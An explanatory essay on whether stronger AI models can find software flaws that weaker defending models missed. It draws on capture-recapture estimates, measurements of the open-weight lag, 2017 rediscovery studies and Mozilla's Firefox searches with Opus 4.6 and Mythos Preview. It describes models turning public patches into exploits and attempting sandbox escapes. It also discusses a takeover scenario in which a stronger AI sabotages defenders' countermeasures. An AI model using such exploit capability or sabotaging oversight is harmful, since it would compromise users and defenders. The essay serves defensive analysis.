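# Can a stronger AI find software flaws that weaker defending AIs missed?

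## The question and how it can be measured

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider do what the owner meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running commands on a company's server. Defenders search for flaws to repair them, attackers search for flaws to use them, and AI models now do much of the searching for both. A defender often has to use a model that is some months behind the strongest one. The question is how many usable flaws someone with the strongest model could still find in a program after such a defender has searched it and repaired every flaw the search found.

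Nobody can directly count the flaws left in a piece of software, because a flaw that no one has found looks like correct code. Researchers instead compare what different searchers found in the same software and infer how many flaws remain. This inference is easy to get wrong.

### Flaws, exploits and repairs

A common flaw is the buffer overflow. For example, a program sets aside memory for 100 characters, accepts 200, and writes the extra characters over whatever is stored next to that memory. An attacker who knows about the overflow still has to work out which input will overwrite the right bytes to make the computer run the attacker's commands instead of crashing. A working method of using a flaw to gain access or control is called an exploit. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, treats finding flaws and building exploits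 as separate abilities because a model can improve greatly at one and only a little at the other.

An attacker needs several exploits in sequence, called an exploit chain, to compromise a well-defended product. A modern browser, for example, runs each page's code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what compromised code can reach. An attacker who takes over the page needs another exploit to escape the sandbox.

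Developers repair a flaw with a patch, which is a change to the code. A flaw is a zero-day while the developers do not know about it or have no patch to offer. A finished patch protects users only once it is running on their machines, and the delay is called the patch gap. During this gap, a careful reader can work out from the published patch where the flaw was, so an attacker can exploit a flaw that the defender has already found. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model built attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing per release. These attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a web page.

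Fuzzing, the older automatic way to search for flaws, runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. It requires no understanding of the code, and it tends to miss flaws that only a rare combination of inputs will trigger. A language model can read the code and reason about where it might fail. It usually does this inside a harness, which is software that gives the model code, tools, instructions and a way to test its findings. The testing weeds out false positives, which are reported flaws that turn out not to be real.

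When a stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one missed, a better harness or a larger computing budget may explain some of the difference. In tests by the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap (*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar effect from computing. When Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, the hacking tasks it could manage went from those that take a human about 3 hours to those that take more than 10.

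### Two views of a small lead

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI with goals of its own takes control of the world and kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that July with *My response to AI 2027*. He accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument but objects to its last step, arguing that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

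Buterin thinks the "endgame" in software strongly favours defence. He expects well-made code to contain fewer and fewer bugs per thousand lines, and he points to better sandboxing. His main argument is that once AI systems that find bugs or prove code correct are openly available, developers can run them on every change before releasing it. Attackers then search code from which developers have already removed everything such tools can find. He makes exceptions for flaws that arise because nobody has stated precisely what the program should do, and for software where security matters little and people would rather have more features. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. His trendline for bug rates comes from an AI-written survey, which is weak evidence, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than mainstream expert opinion.

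His argument is about cases where one actor has a small lead. He concedes that an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term, and that defence is "unrealistic precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead".

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that at the speed of progress the scenario assumes, a six-month lead is probably too much, and he fears that defending AIs that far behind will lose. The stronger AI might think of a strategy that they had not thought of, or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the front. Kokotajlo was writing about attacks in general, with biological weapons as the example. His first reason resembles an old complaint of software security engineers, that the defender has to close every way in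 because an attacker needs only one that was overlooked, or a few where the target is layered.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that six months seems tolerable because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would take years. This argument is weaker for software, because an exploit can be used the day it works. Critics and supporters of *AI 2027* also disagree about whether defenders would use the tools they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked in the comments on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive AI can be relied on to stay ahead. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, suggests that attackers may look for flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand.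 Such an attacker would use the newest model on code that the defender had last searched with an older one.

Neither man thinks a lead of a given number of months always confers the same amount of power. Buterin explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and a sudden leap could give everything to whoever makes it first. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the speed of AI progress, which no study of software flaws can settle. The other part can be measured by taking two models of known strength and seeing what the stronger one finds in code that the weaker one has already searched.

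### What the weaker model leaves behind

Call the flaws still present after the defender has searched and repaired the remainder. If a program has N flaws and the weak model finds W of them, all of which the owner repairs, the remainder is N − W. The number that a strong model will then find is

(N − W) × P(strong finds | weak missed),

where the last term is the probability that the strong model finds a flaw, given that the weak model missed it. Published comparisons often give only the two models' totals, and this probability cannot be worked out from them.

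In an invented example, a large body of software has 1,000 flaws: 600 easy, 300 medium and 100 hard. The weak model finds 95% of the easy flaws, 40% of the medium and 1% of the hard. The strong model finds 99%, 80% and 20%. Within each class, the two models' finds are independent, so the strong model is as likely to find a medium flaw that the weak model missed as any other medium flaw.

| Class | Flaws | Weak model finds | Remainder | Strong model would find in the unrepaired code | Found by both | Left for the strong model |
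|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 570 | 30 | 594 | 564.3 | 29.7 |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 96 | 144 |
| Hard | 100 | 1 | 99 | 20 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 691 | 309 | 854 | 660.5 | 193.5 |

The overlap, the share of the strong model's finds that the weak model also found, is about 77%. Even with this overlap, the strong model finds about 194 of the 309 flaws that the weak model missed, so the conditional probability is about 63%. That is still high, though lower than the strong model's 85% success on the whole set, because the weak model has removed most of the easy flaws.

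Three-quarters of those 194 flaws are of medium difficulty, and the weak model could have found any of them but happened not to. Only about 20 come from the hard class, where the strong model has an ability that the weak one nearly lacks. A defender who ran the weak model a second time would cut the 194 to about 108 if the two runs were independent, but real runs of one model may keep missing the same flaws.

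With the same totals, 691 and 854, the number of flaws left for the strong model to use depends on which flaws each model finds. If the strong model finds everything that the weak one finds, it has 163 left to use. If it is good at exactly what the weak model is bad at, it can find all 309 flaws that the weak model missed. Two equally strong models, each finding 691, could each find between 0 and 309 flaws that the other missed. Near-equality in strength is therefore not enough to give the protection that Buterin's argument requires. The models also have to find largely the same flaws, or the defenders have to search with enough different models to cover what any one of them misses.

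Many flaws support no useful exploit, and many of the others sit behind a sandbox, so there are fewer ways into a system than there are flaws. But an attacker does not need 194 flaws. If a small program had ten flaws in the same proportions as before, the strong model would find about two on average after the weak model's search and the repairs, and the chance that it would find none would be about 8%.

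### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

In the example, N is known because it is invented. For real software, researchers can estimate N with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist nets some fish, marks them, puts them back and later nets a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

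With flaws, two searches take the place of the two nettings. Say the first finds A flaws and the second finds B, with C in common. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, then the share of the second searcher's finds that the first also made, C/B, should be close to the share of all flaws that the first searcher found, A/N. Setting the two equal gives

N ≈ A × B / C.

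If one search finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, with 30 found by both, the estimated total is about 100. Together the searches find 80 different flaws, so about 20 would remain unfound.

The two searchers have to examine the same version of the code. If the owner repairs the flaws the first searcher found before the second begins, the second cannot find them again, so C is zero. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which can be hard when one mistake causes crashes in several places.

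Even a clean comparison will mislead when some flaws are harder to find than others. In the worked example, the formula gives 691 × 854 / 660.5, or about 893 flaws, but the true number is 1,000. The error is proportionally much larger for the flaws that both models missed. They found about 884 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that only 9 are left, when there are about 115. The formula goes wrong because both models find the easy flaws. This makes C, the number of flaws found by both, large, so the searches appear to have covered nearly everything.

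Sorting flaws by difficulty first would remove this bias, and within the medium class the formula returns exactly 300. But somebody has to judge the difficulty of flaws that only one search, or neither, found. In the hard class, where a strong attacker has the clearest advantage, the expected number of flaws found by both searches is also only 0.2. Most real comparisons would have none, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

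Shared blind spots push the estimate in the same direction. If neither model can recognise a certain kind of flaw, no flaw of that kind appears in A, B or C, so the estimate leaves those flaws out. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies would not produce many independent AIs, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data. That similarity could also lead the models to overlook the same flaws. Adding more defenders helps little if all their models share a blind spot that the attacker's model lacks. If the attacker's model has it too, the flaws stay in the code, but that attacker cannot use them.

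The estimated total can also be too high. Two searchers who divide the code between them, or who deliberately look for different kinds of flaw, will find few of the same flaws, so C will be too small. A low overlap in real data can therefore mean that many flaws remain undiscovered, or only that the searchers were looking in different places.

### How large the margin is now

The best current measurements of one AI's small lead over another compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Most of the testers wanted to know how long defenders have before attackers can download models as capable as today's best. The same figures indicate how far behind a defender that relied on open-weight models would be.

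In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others requiring an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks to test on. It also says its results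 probably underrate the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated that lag using an index that combines many cybersecurity tests into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

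AISI and Epoch AI disagree less than their figures suggest, because they measure the lag between open-weight and closed models differently. AISI counts the months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that equals it. Epoch AI counts back from October, although Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 would trail by four or five months. Epoch AI's method is closer to a defender's situation, because the defender falls further behind each month until the next open-weight release. Lyptus Research had earlier put the lag on attack tasks at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

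A lag of a few months between models can mean a large difference in what they achieve. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's 285 hacking puzzles, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 66% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Both of those models date from April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February, then closed models improved from about 39% to 66% or more in about two months. The gap can be even larger in building exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 never reached the highest level of control in 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

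Most of these tests do not isolate the ability to find flaws. They set puzzles, simulate networks with weaknesses placed in them, or give the model a known flaw and ask for an exploit. In June 2026, the best models were already close to the maximum score on every test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knew of. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai has reported that GLM-5.3 beats two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test named CyberGym. But ranking first on CyberGym is weak evidence of this ability, because the test gives the model a description of a past flaw and asks it to cause a crash, and Epoch AI suspects that strong models have essentially saturated it. Iozzo's results suggest that the gap between open-weight and closed models in finding flaws may be narrower than the lag in months implies.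 None of these results provides the percentages assumed in the worked example, which can only be measured by having more than one model search real software.

The weaker models are cheaper to run. One long run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model that did less well. A defender could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

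All these lags are between models that outsiders could test, but the leading laboratories hold stronger ones that they have not released. Mythos Preview was at first almost in that position. In April 2026 Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair critical software early. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call this a head start for defenders. They judged five months later that GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building exploits. If a leader instead kept its model to itself, defenders would be behind by the lag of whatever model they could get, open-weight or closed, plus the time the leader's model had existed in private. The published tests do not measure that private period.

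## Human researchers: how often two people find the same flaw

In 2017, before AI models searched code, two studies measured the rediscovery rate, which is how often people, with or without fuzzers, independently find a flaw that someone else already knows about. Both addressed a dispute over whether the US government should keep zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) for spying or report them for repair. If outsiders rarely find the same flaws, keeping one secret adds little risk for the public. The rediscovery rate also suggests how much of an attacker's stock of flaws other people would find.

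The belief that rediscovery is rare still shapes how developers handle reports. A finder commonly gives the developer 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. In *SoK*, a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out that this custom is based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime.

### A private stock of exploits

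The lower of the two rates comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group they call BUSBY to hide its identity. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. Ablon and Bogart then checked which of the underlying flaws had become public.

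The share of stockpiled exploits that become public depends on the length of time measured. Ablon and Bogart supposed that the owner of a stockpile regularly discards the exploits that have become public. The median share that had become public since the last clear-out was 5.76% with yearly clear-outs and 0.87% with clear-outs every 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%, or about 36% without the eight flaws that the group itself made public.

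They also used 127 exploits to estimate how long an exploit lasts before an outsider publishes its flaw. Their statistical methods, taken from medical research, allow for exploits that were still secret when the study ended. The average was 6.9 years and the median about 5. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform reliably predicted which exploits would last longer, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

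These lifetimes fit poorly with the 5.76%. An average life of 6.9 years, estimated by assuming a constant risk of discovery, implies that outsiders expose about 13.5% of the secret exploits each year. The 5.76% is a median over years that varied widely, and it seems to count exploits of unknown status and those whose flaw had disappeared when developers rewrote the code. The estimate of average life excludes both groups. Lbath and colleagues quote only the 5.7%, but the same data support a rate more than twice as high.

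BUSBY took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once it had a promising flaw. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955, and the group finished 71% within 31 days. These are calendar days, so they may include months when a researcher had set a difficult exploit aside. The records do not include the time spent finding the flaws, but people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than exploiting it.

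### Flaws reported to developers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, instead used the developers' own records to count how many flaws at least two different parties had reported. It included only flaws rated high or critical, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
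|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Previous estimates, including RAND's, had ranged from about 1% to 9%. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That share is high partly because the records miss later discoveries. Once the developer publishes a fix, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw.

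For the same reason, the true rates are probably higher. The records also miss some rediscoveries that did happen in time. In 2014 two parties found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

These figures come from the revised version of October 2017. The July version, as quoted by RBS, a company that keeps a database of vulnerabilities, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. Later in July, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted that they had wrongly trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of these duplicates were repeated reports of the same flaw from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic fuzzing system, and others were several reports from one person.

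The other error concerned the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Herr and colleagues had combined their rates with an outside estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws to suggest that rediscovery of those flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier conceded that this was at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the agencies knows which flaws they keep. The October version omits it.

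For that version, the team checked Chrome's duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the stable release that most people use, and counted a duplicate only if the reports came from two different reporters. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

The revised count still includes cases where ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues defend including them because fuzzing is part of how Google searches and attackers can run fuzzers too. This reasoning is sound if the question is whether a defender would have caught a flaw that an attacker found. But including these cases means that the Chrome figure does not measure only the overlap between people reading code.

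A larger study of the two browsers found somewhat lower rates. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined about 25,000 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,000 for Firefox, at all levels of severity. In stable releases, a second party had also found 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's.

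### Why the rates differ

RAND's 5.7% is the share of one skilled team's secret flaws that became public in a typical year. Harvard's 12.7% is the share of all reported flaws that were reported a second time, usually before they were fixed. Neither figure measures the overlap between two particular searchers. If two people each report 100 flaws and have 22 in common, each has found 22% of what the other found, but only about 12% of the 178 different flaws have two finders. Thousands of people report flaws in Chrome and Android, so the overlap between any two of them is probably far smaller than 22%.

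The kinds of flaw also differ. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, while developers receive reports of every kind. Fewer people seem to find harder or more serious flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

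The studies also count matches differently. Some BUSBY exploits relied on several flaws, and Ablon and Bogart counted the whole exploit as exposed once any one of those flaws became public, which raises their rate. They could not tell when another secretive group had found the same flaw or when the developer had fixed it without saying so, which lowers the rate. In the Harvard data, someone had to judge whether two reports described the same flaw, and people seeking several payments sometimes submit one flaw under different names.

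Like RBS, Herr and colleagues objected that nobody outside RAND can check its data. They added that only about 127 of the exploits had usable dates, roughly nine for each year of the study. They particularly doubted RAND's finding that under 1% of flaws were found again within 90 days, since their own three-month figures were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. The 6.9-year average life implies a rate of about 3.5% in 90 days, which is still below both of those figures.

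RBS also thought that a rate ranging from under 1% to 40% cast doubt on the whole finding. This objection is weak, since any such rate rises as the period it covers gets longer. RBS's criticism of the 22-day median is stronger, because some common website flaws are so easy to exploit that a list of 500 of them would give a median of one day. Ablon and Bogart had warned that their results apply only to similar collections of exploits.

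### Which findings carry over to AI

Even at the higher rates, most flaws had only one known finder. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be plentiful, very hard to find, or both. If a program has 10,000 equally findable flaws and two people working independently find 100 each, they will have about one in common. Repairing everything the first person found would then remove only about one of the second person's 100 flaws. If human overlap is low because flaws are plentiful, a defender must search very extensively to hinder an attacker.

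But people also look in different places. BUSBY's most productive researcher built 41 exploits, all for Linux. Some private teams take pride in never using automatic tools, while many people who report flaws to developers rely on fuzzers, which find different flaws. A team that already has a few exploits for a target has little reason to look for more. Atefi and colleagues found that browser developers' own staff, outside researchers and attackers tended to find different types of flaw.

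The number of people looking for flaws was also small. Ablon and Bogart collected estimates of between 300 and 3,000 top-level researchers. Across all years, BUSBY found 23 of its flaws in January but only 8 in August, and Ablon and Bogart suggest summer holidays as one explanation.

The rediscovery rate rises more slowly than the number of people searching. Chromium's stable releases had about 6.5 times as many outside people reporting flaws as its development releases, and repairs took about 6.5 times as long, but the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that the flaws left in stable releases are harder to find.

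AI most directly changes the amount of searching. Trained human experts are scarce, but anyone who can pay for the computing can run another copy of a model. If each of the two searchers in the example could find 5,000 of the 10,000 flaws, about half of each one's finds would be shared, even though the number of flaws hasn't changed. Low overlap among people who each examined a small part of the code is therefore weak evidence that models able to examine all of it would also overlap little.

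Public records from 2026 suggest that flaws lasted so long partly because searching was limited. Lbath and colleagues found that disclosures more than doubled that year. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. The records cannot show whether the new finds came from more searching or better searching.

Searchers who use similar models also vary less in where they look. Ablon and Bogart noted that if researchers all used the same techniques, they could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Many users giving one model similar instructions come close to that case, which fits the many duplicate reports that Linux developers now receive. However, *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested ten cheaper models on flaws that AI had already found, reports that the flaws they missed overlapped only partly.

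An attacker using a public model should not expect the flaws it finds to stay secret for 6.9 years, or others to find only 5.7% of them in a year, because anyone else can point the same model at the same code. An attacker with a stronger, unreleased model may know of flaws that no available model can find. Defenders could become able to find many of these at once when they get a comparable model, so how long the flaws stay useful may depend more on the length of the attacker's lead than on any rate from 2017. The 22 days are no guide either, because they measure how long human specialists took, including time when nobody was working on the exploit.

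RAND's long-run figure is the result most relevant to a small AI lead. After as much as 14 years, outsiders had exposed only about 36% of the flaws one small, skilled team had found, even though many in the trade estimate that at least ten times as many people look for flaws to make public as look for them to exploit in secret. Some of that gap reflects different aims, and many of the exploits were only a few years old when the study ended. Even so, the figure is a reason to doubt that many weaker searchers will find most of what a stronger one can.

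## Firefox: a stronger model searches after a weaker one

In the studies of human researchers, nobody could say who was the better searcher. In early 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 searched Mozilla's Firefox browser for flaws, Mozilla fixed the ones it found, and Anthropic's clearly stronger Mythos Preview then searched the fixed code. Flaws in Firefox are hard to find because Mozilla has long run fuzzers on it and pays outsiders who report flaws.

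### The two searches

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first search. The team first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce past Firefox flaws in old versions of the code. It reproduced many of them, but some might have been in its training data. The team therefore gave it the current version, in which any flaw it found would be new, beginning with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code that web pages supply. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released, so an attacker may be able to put other data there. While the team was checking and submitting this flaw, the model found fifty more inputs that caused crashes.

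In two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. The other reports, about 90, were about other kinds of bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla fixed the 22 vulnerabilities with the release of Firefox 148.

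Mozilla then built its own harness, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 had only read the code and had raised too many false alarms to be useful. The new harness let a model write and run tests, so the model could discard suspected flaws it could not reproduce. Mozilla's staff first used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, watching the runs and adjusting the instructions. Later they ran many searches at once, each on a single file. They also built a system around the harness to remove duplicates, rate the flaws and track repairs.

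When Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's staff could simply swap it in for the weaker model. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

Mozilla published twelve sample reports from its work with Mythos Preview and other models. One flaw was 15 years old and another 20. A third, in how Firefox handled tables, could be triggered by a very small test page, but fuzzers had missed it for years. A cell in a web table can span several rows, and Firefox stored the number of rows in a field that cannot hold more than 65,535. Firefox normally capped the number, but a special setting bypassed the cap, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the field.

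### What the severity ratings mean

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker can trigger a high-severity flaw when the victim does something normal, such as visiting a web page. A moderate flaw would be rated high, except that the victim has to do something unusual and complicated. A low-severity flaw does little harm, such as causing a safe crash. Mozilla sees no technical difference between high and critical flaws, but it reserves the critical rating for those that are already public or that attackers are already using.

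Mozilla bases a high rating on the symptoms of a crash, such as a use-after-free, so a flaw can receive one without anyone having shown that an attack works. Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort. Its staff generally do not build exploits to check, because doing so would take time away from finding and repairing flaws and might lead them to wrongly dismiss a flaw that a more capable attacker could use.

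A working exploit for one of these flaws would usually be only one part of an exploit chain, which may also have to get around the operating system's protections. Several of the sample reports describe sandbox escapes, which assume that the attacker already controls a sandboxed process. To simulate this, Mozilla let the model change Firefox's code, provided the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. Mozilla has not said how many complete chains the 180 high-severity flaws would make.

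Some early readers doubted that the flaws were serious. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, because Mozilla's official list for Firefox 150 had more than 40 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and credited only three to Claude. Mozilla later explained that it had grouped the bugs it found internally under three other CVEs, which covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The three credited to Claude came from earlier reports by Anthropic.

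Mythos Preview, the stronger model, found many more flaws than Opus 4.6, but the share rated high in severity was almost the same, at 66% compared with 64%. The ratings do not measure how hard a flaw is to find, so they cannot show how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 could not have found.

### How much of the increase came from the model

At least these 271 flaws remained after the two-week search with Opus 4.6, except for any introduced by new code between the two releases. The count does not measure how much more Mythos Preview can find than Opus 4.6, because much else changed between the searches.

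| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system |
| Where it looked | JavaScript engine first, then other areas | Files and functions that staff and automatic signals picked out |
| Length of search | Two weeks | Unknown |
| Number of runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| What the total counts | CVE entries | Individual bugs |
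| Total | 22 | 271 |

Mozilla says AI bug reports improved because the models became more capable and its own techniques for using them improved dramatically. It also put far more people to work, and more than 100 contributed code to the repairs.

Anthropic and Mozilla also count flaws in different units. Anthropic's graph shows the 22 flaws exceeding the total from all sources in any month of 2025, while Mozilla's shows 20 to 30 security fixes in each month of that year. The likely reason is that one CVE entry could cover many bugs that Mozilla had found itself.

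Commenters on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a post on a Linux news site, argued over whether the comparison had a baseline. One, malmedal, thought the 22 flaws from Opus 4.6 provided one. Another, aphedges, replied that both models should have searched the same code under the same conditions. That objection is right if the question is how much the model contributed. A third, fraetor, cited AISI's tests of Mythos Preview to suggest that existing models could probably have found most of the flaws, though at a lower rate. If so, most of the 271 flaws would belong to the medium class in the worked example.

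Mozilla's figures for April give some support to that view. It fixed 423 security bugs that month, including the 271 that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41 of the others, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases. Another third came from other models run in the same harness, and the rest from fuzzing and other methods. In total, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs fixed in April, and the other models found about 37.

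That is a ratio of about eight to one with the same harness. But Mozilla has not said how many runs each model had or which files it searched, and its staff had less reason to use other models once they had Mythos Preview. The figures also don't show how many flaws both kinds of model found, because the system removes duplicates. They do show that other models, presumably weaker ones, were still finding new flaws two months after Anthropic's search, so weaker models could find some of the flaws that search had missed.

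The weaker models' total also looks larger once February and March are included. Mozilla made 60 to 70 repairs in each of those months, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. If weaker models account for the whole increase, they contributed 60 to 100 repairs in those two months. Adding April's 37 brings their total to roughly 100 to 140. Mythos Preview would then have found two to three times as many flaws as the weaker models, rather than twelve times as many (271 compared with 22). The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because reports from outsiders also rose during these months.

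None of this gives the probability that Mythos Preview finds a flaw that Opus 4.6 has missed. Only a comparison like the one aphedges described could measure that.

### An escape route that stayed closed

The harness also recorded the models' failed attempts. Many involved prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects take shared properties. An attacker who changes a prototype affects every object that relies on it. In recent years, several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes in the privileged parent process, which runs outside the sandbox.

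Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that code could no longer alter them, instead of repairing each of these escapes separately. When the staff later read the harness's logs, they saw that the frozen prototypes had stopped many attempts by the models to escape this way.

When defenders fix flaws one at a time, those their weaker model missed remain for a stronger model to find. In the worked example, these include nearly all the hard flaws. A design change that makes a whole class of flaw impossible removes both the easy and hard flaws in that class, including any that nobody has found, so attackers can't exploit that class however much stronger their model is.

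This protection depends on the barrier being sound. Firefox confines some outside code libraries with a tool called RLBox, and one of Mozilla's sample reports describes an escape through a gap in RLBox's checks on values leaving the confined area. The logs from the frozen prototypes record only the failures of particular models, and a better model might still find a gap there too. Still, a defender can examine one barrier much more thoroughly than all the code behind it.

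Programming languages offer a broader version of the same protection. Rust, which Mozilla helped develop, prevents many memory errors, including most use-after-free errors. But Mozilla says it cannot halt all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code, and Rust prevents only certain common kinds of flaw. On LWN, a commenter called josh argued that AI strengthens the case for such languages, because attackers will find flaws sooner after a release. Another, wtarreau, objected that the new tools also find complex logic errors, which occur in every language. Both can be right, since a memory error is more likely than a logic error to let an attacker take over the whole program.

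### Mozilla's claim that defenders can win

In its April post, Mozilla concluded from the search that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes these words to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

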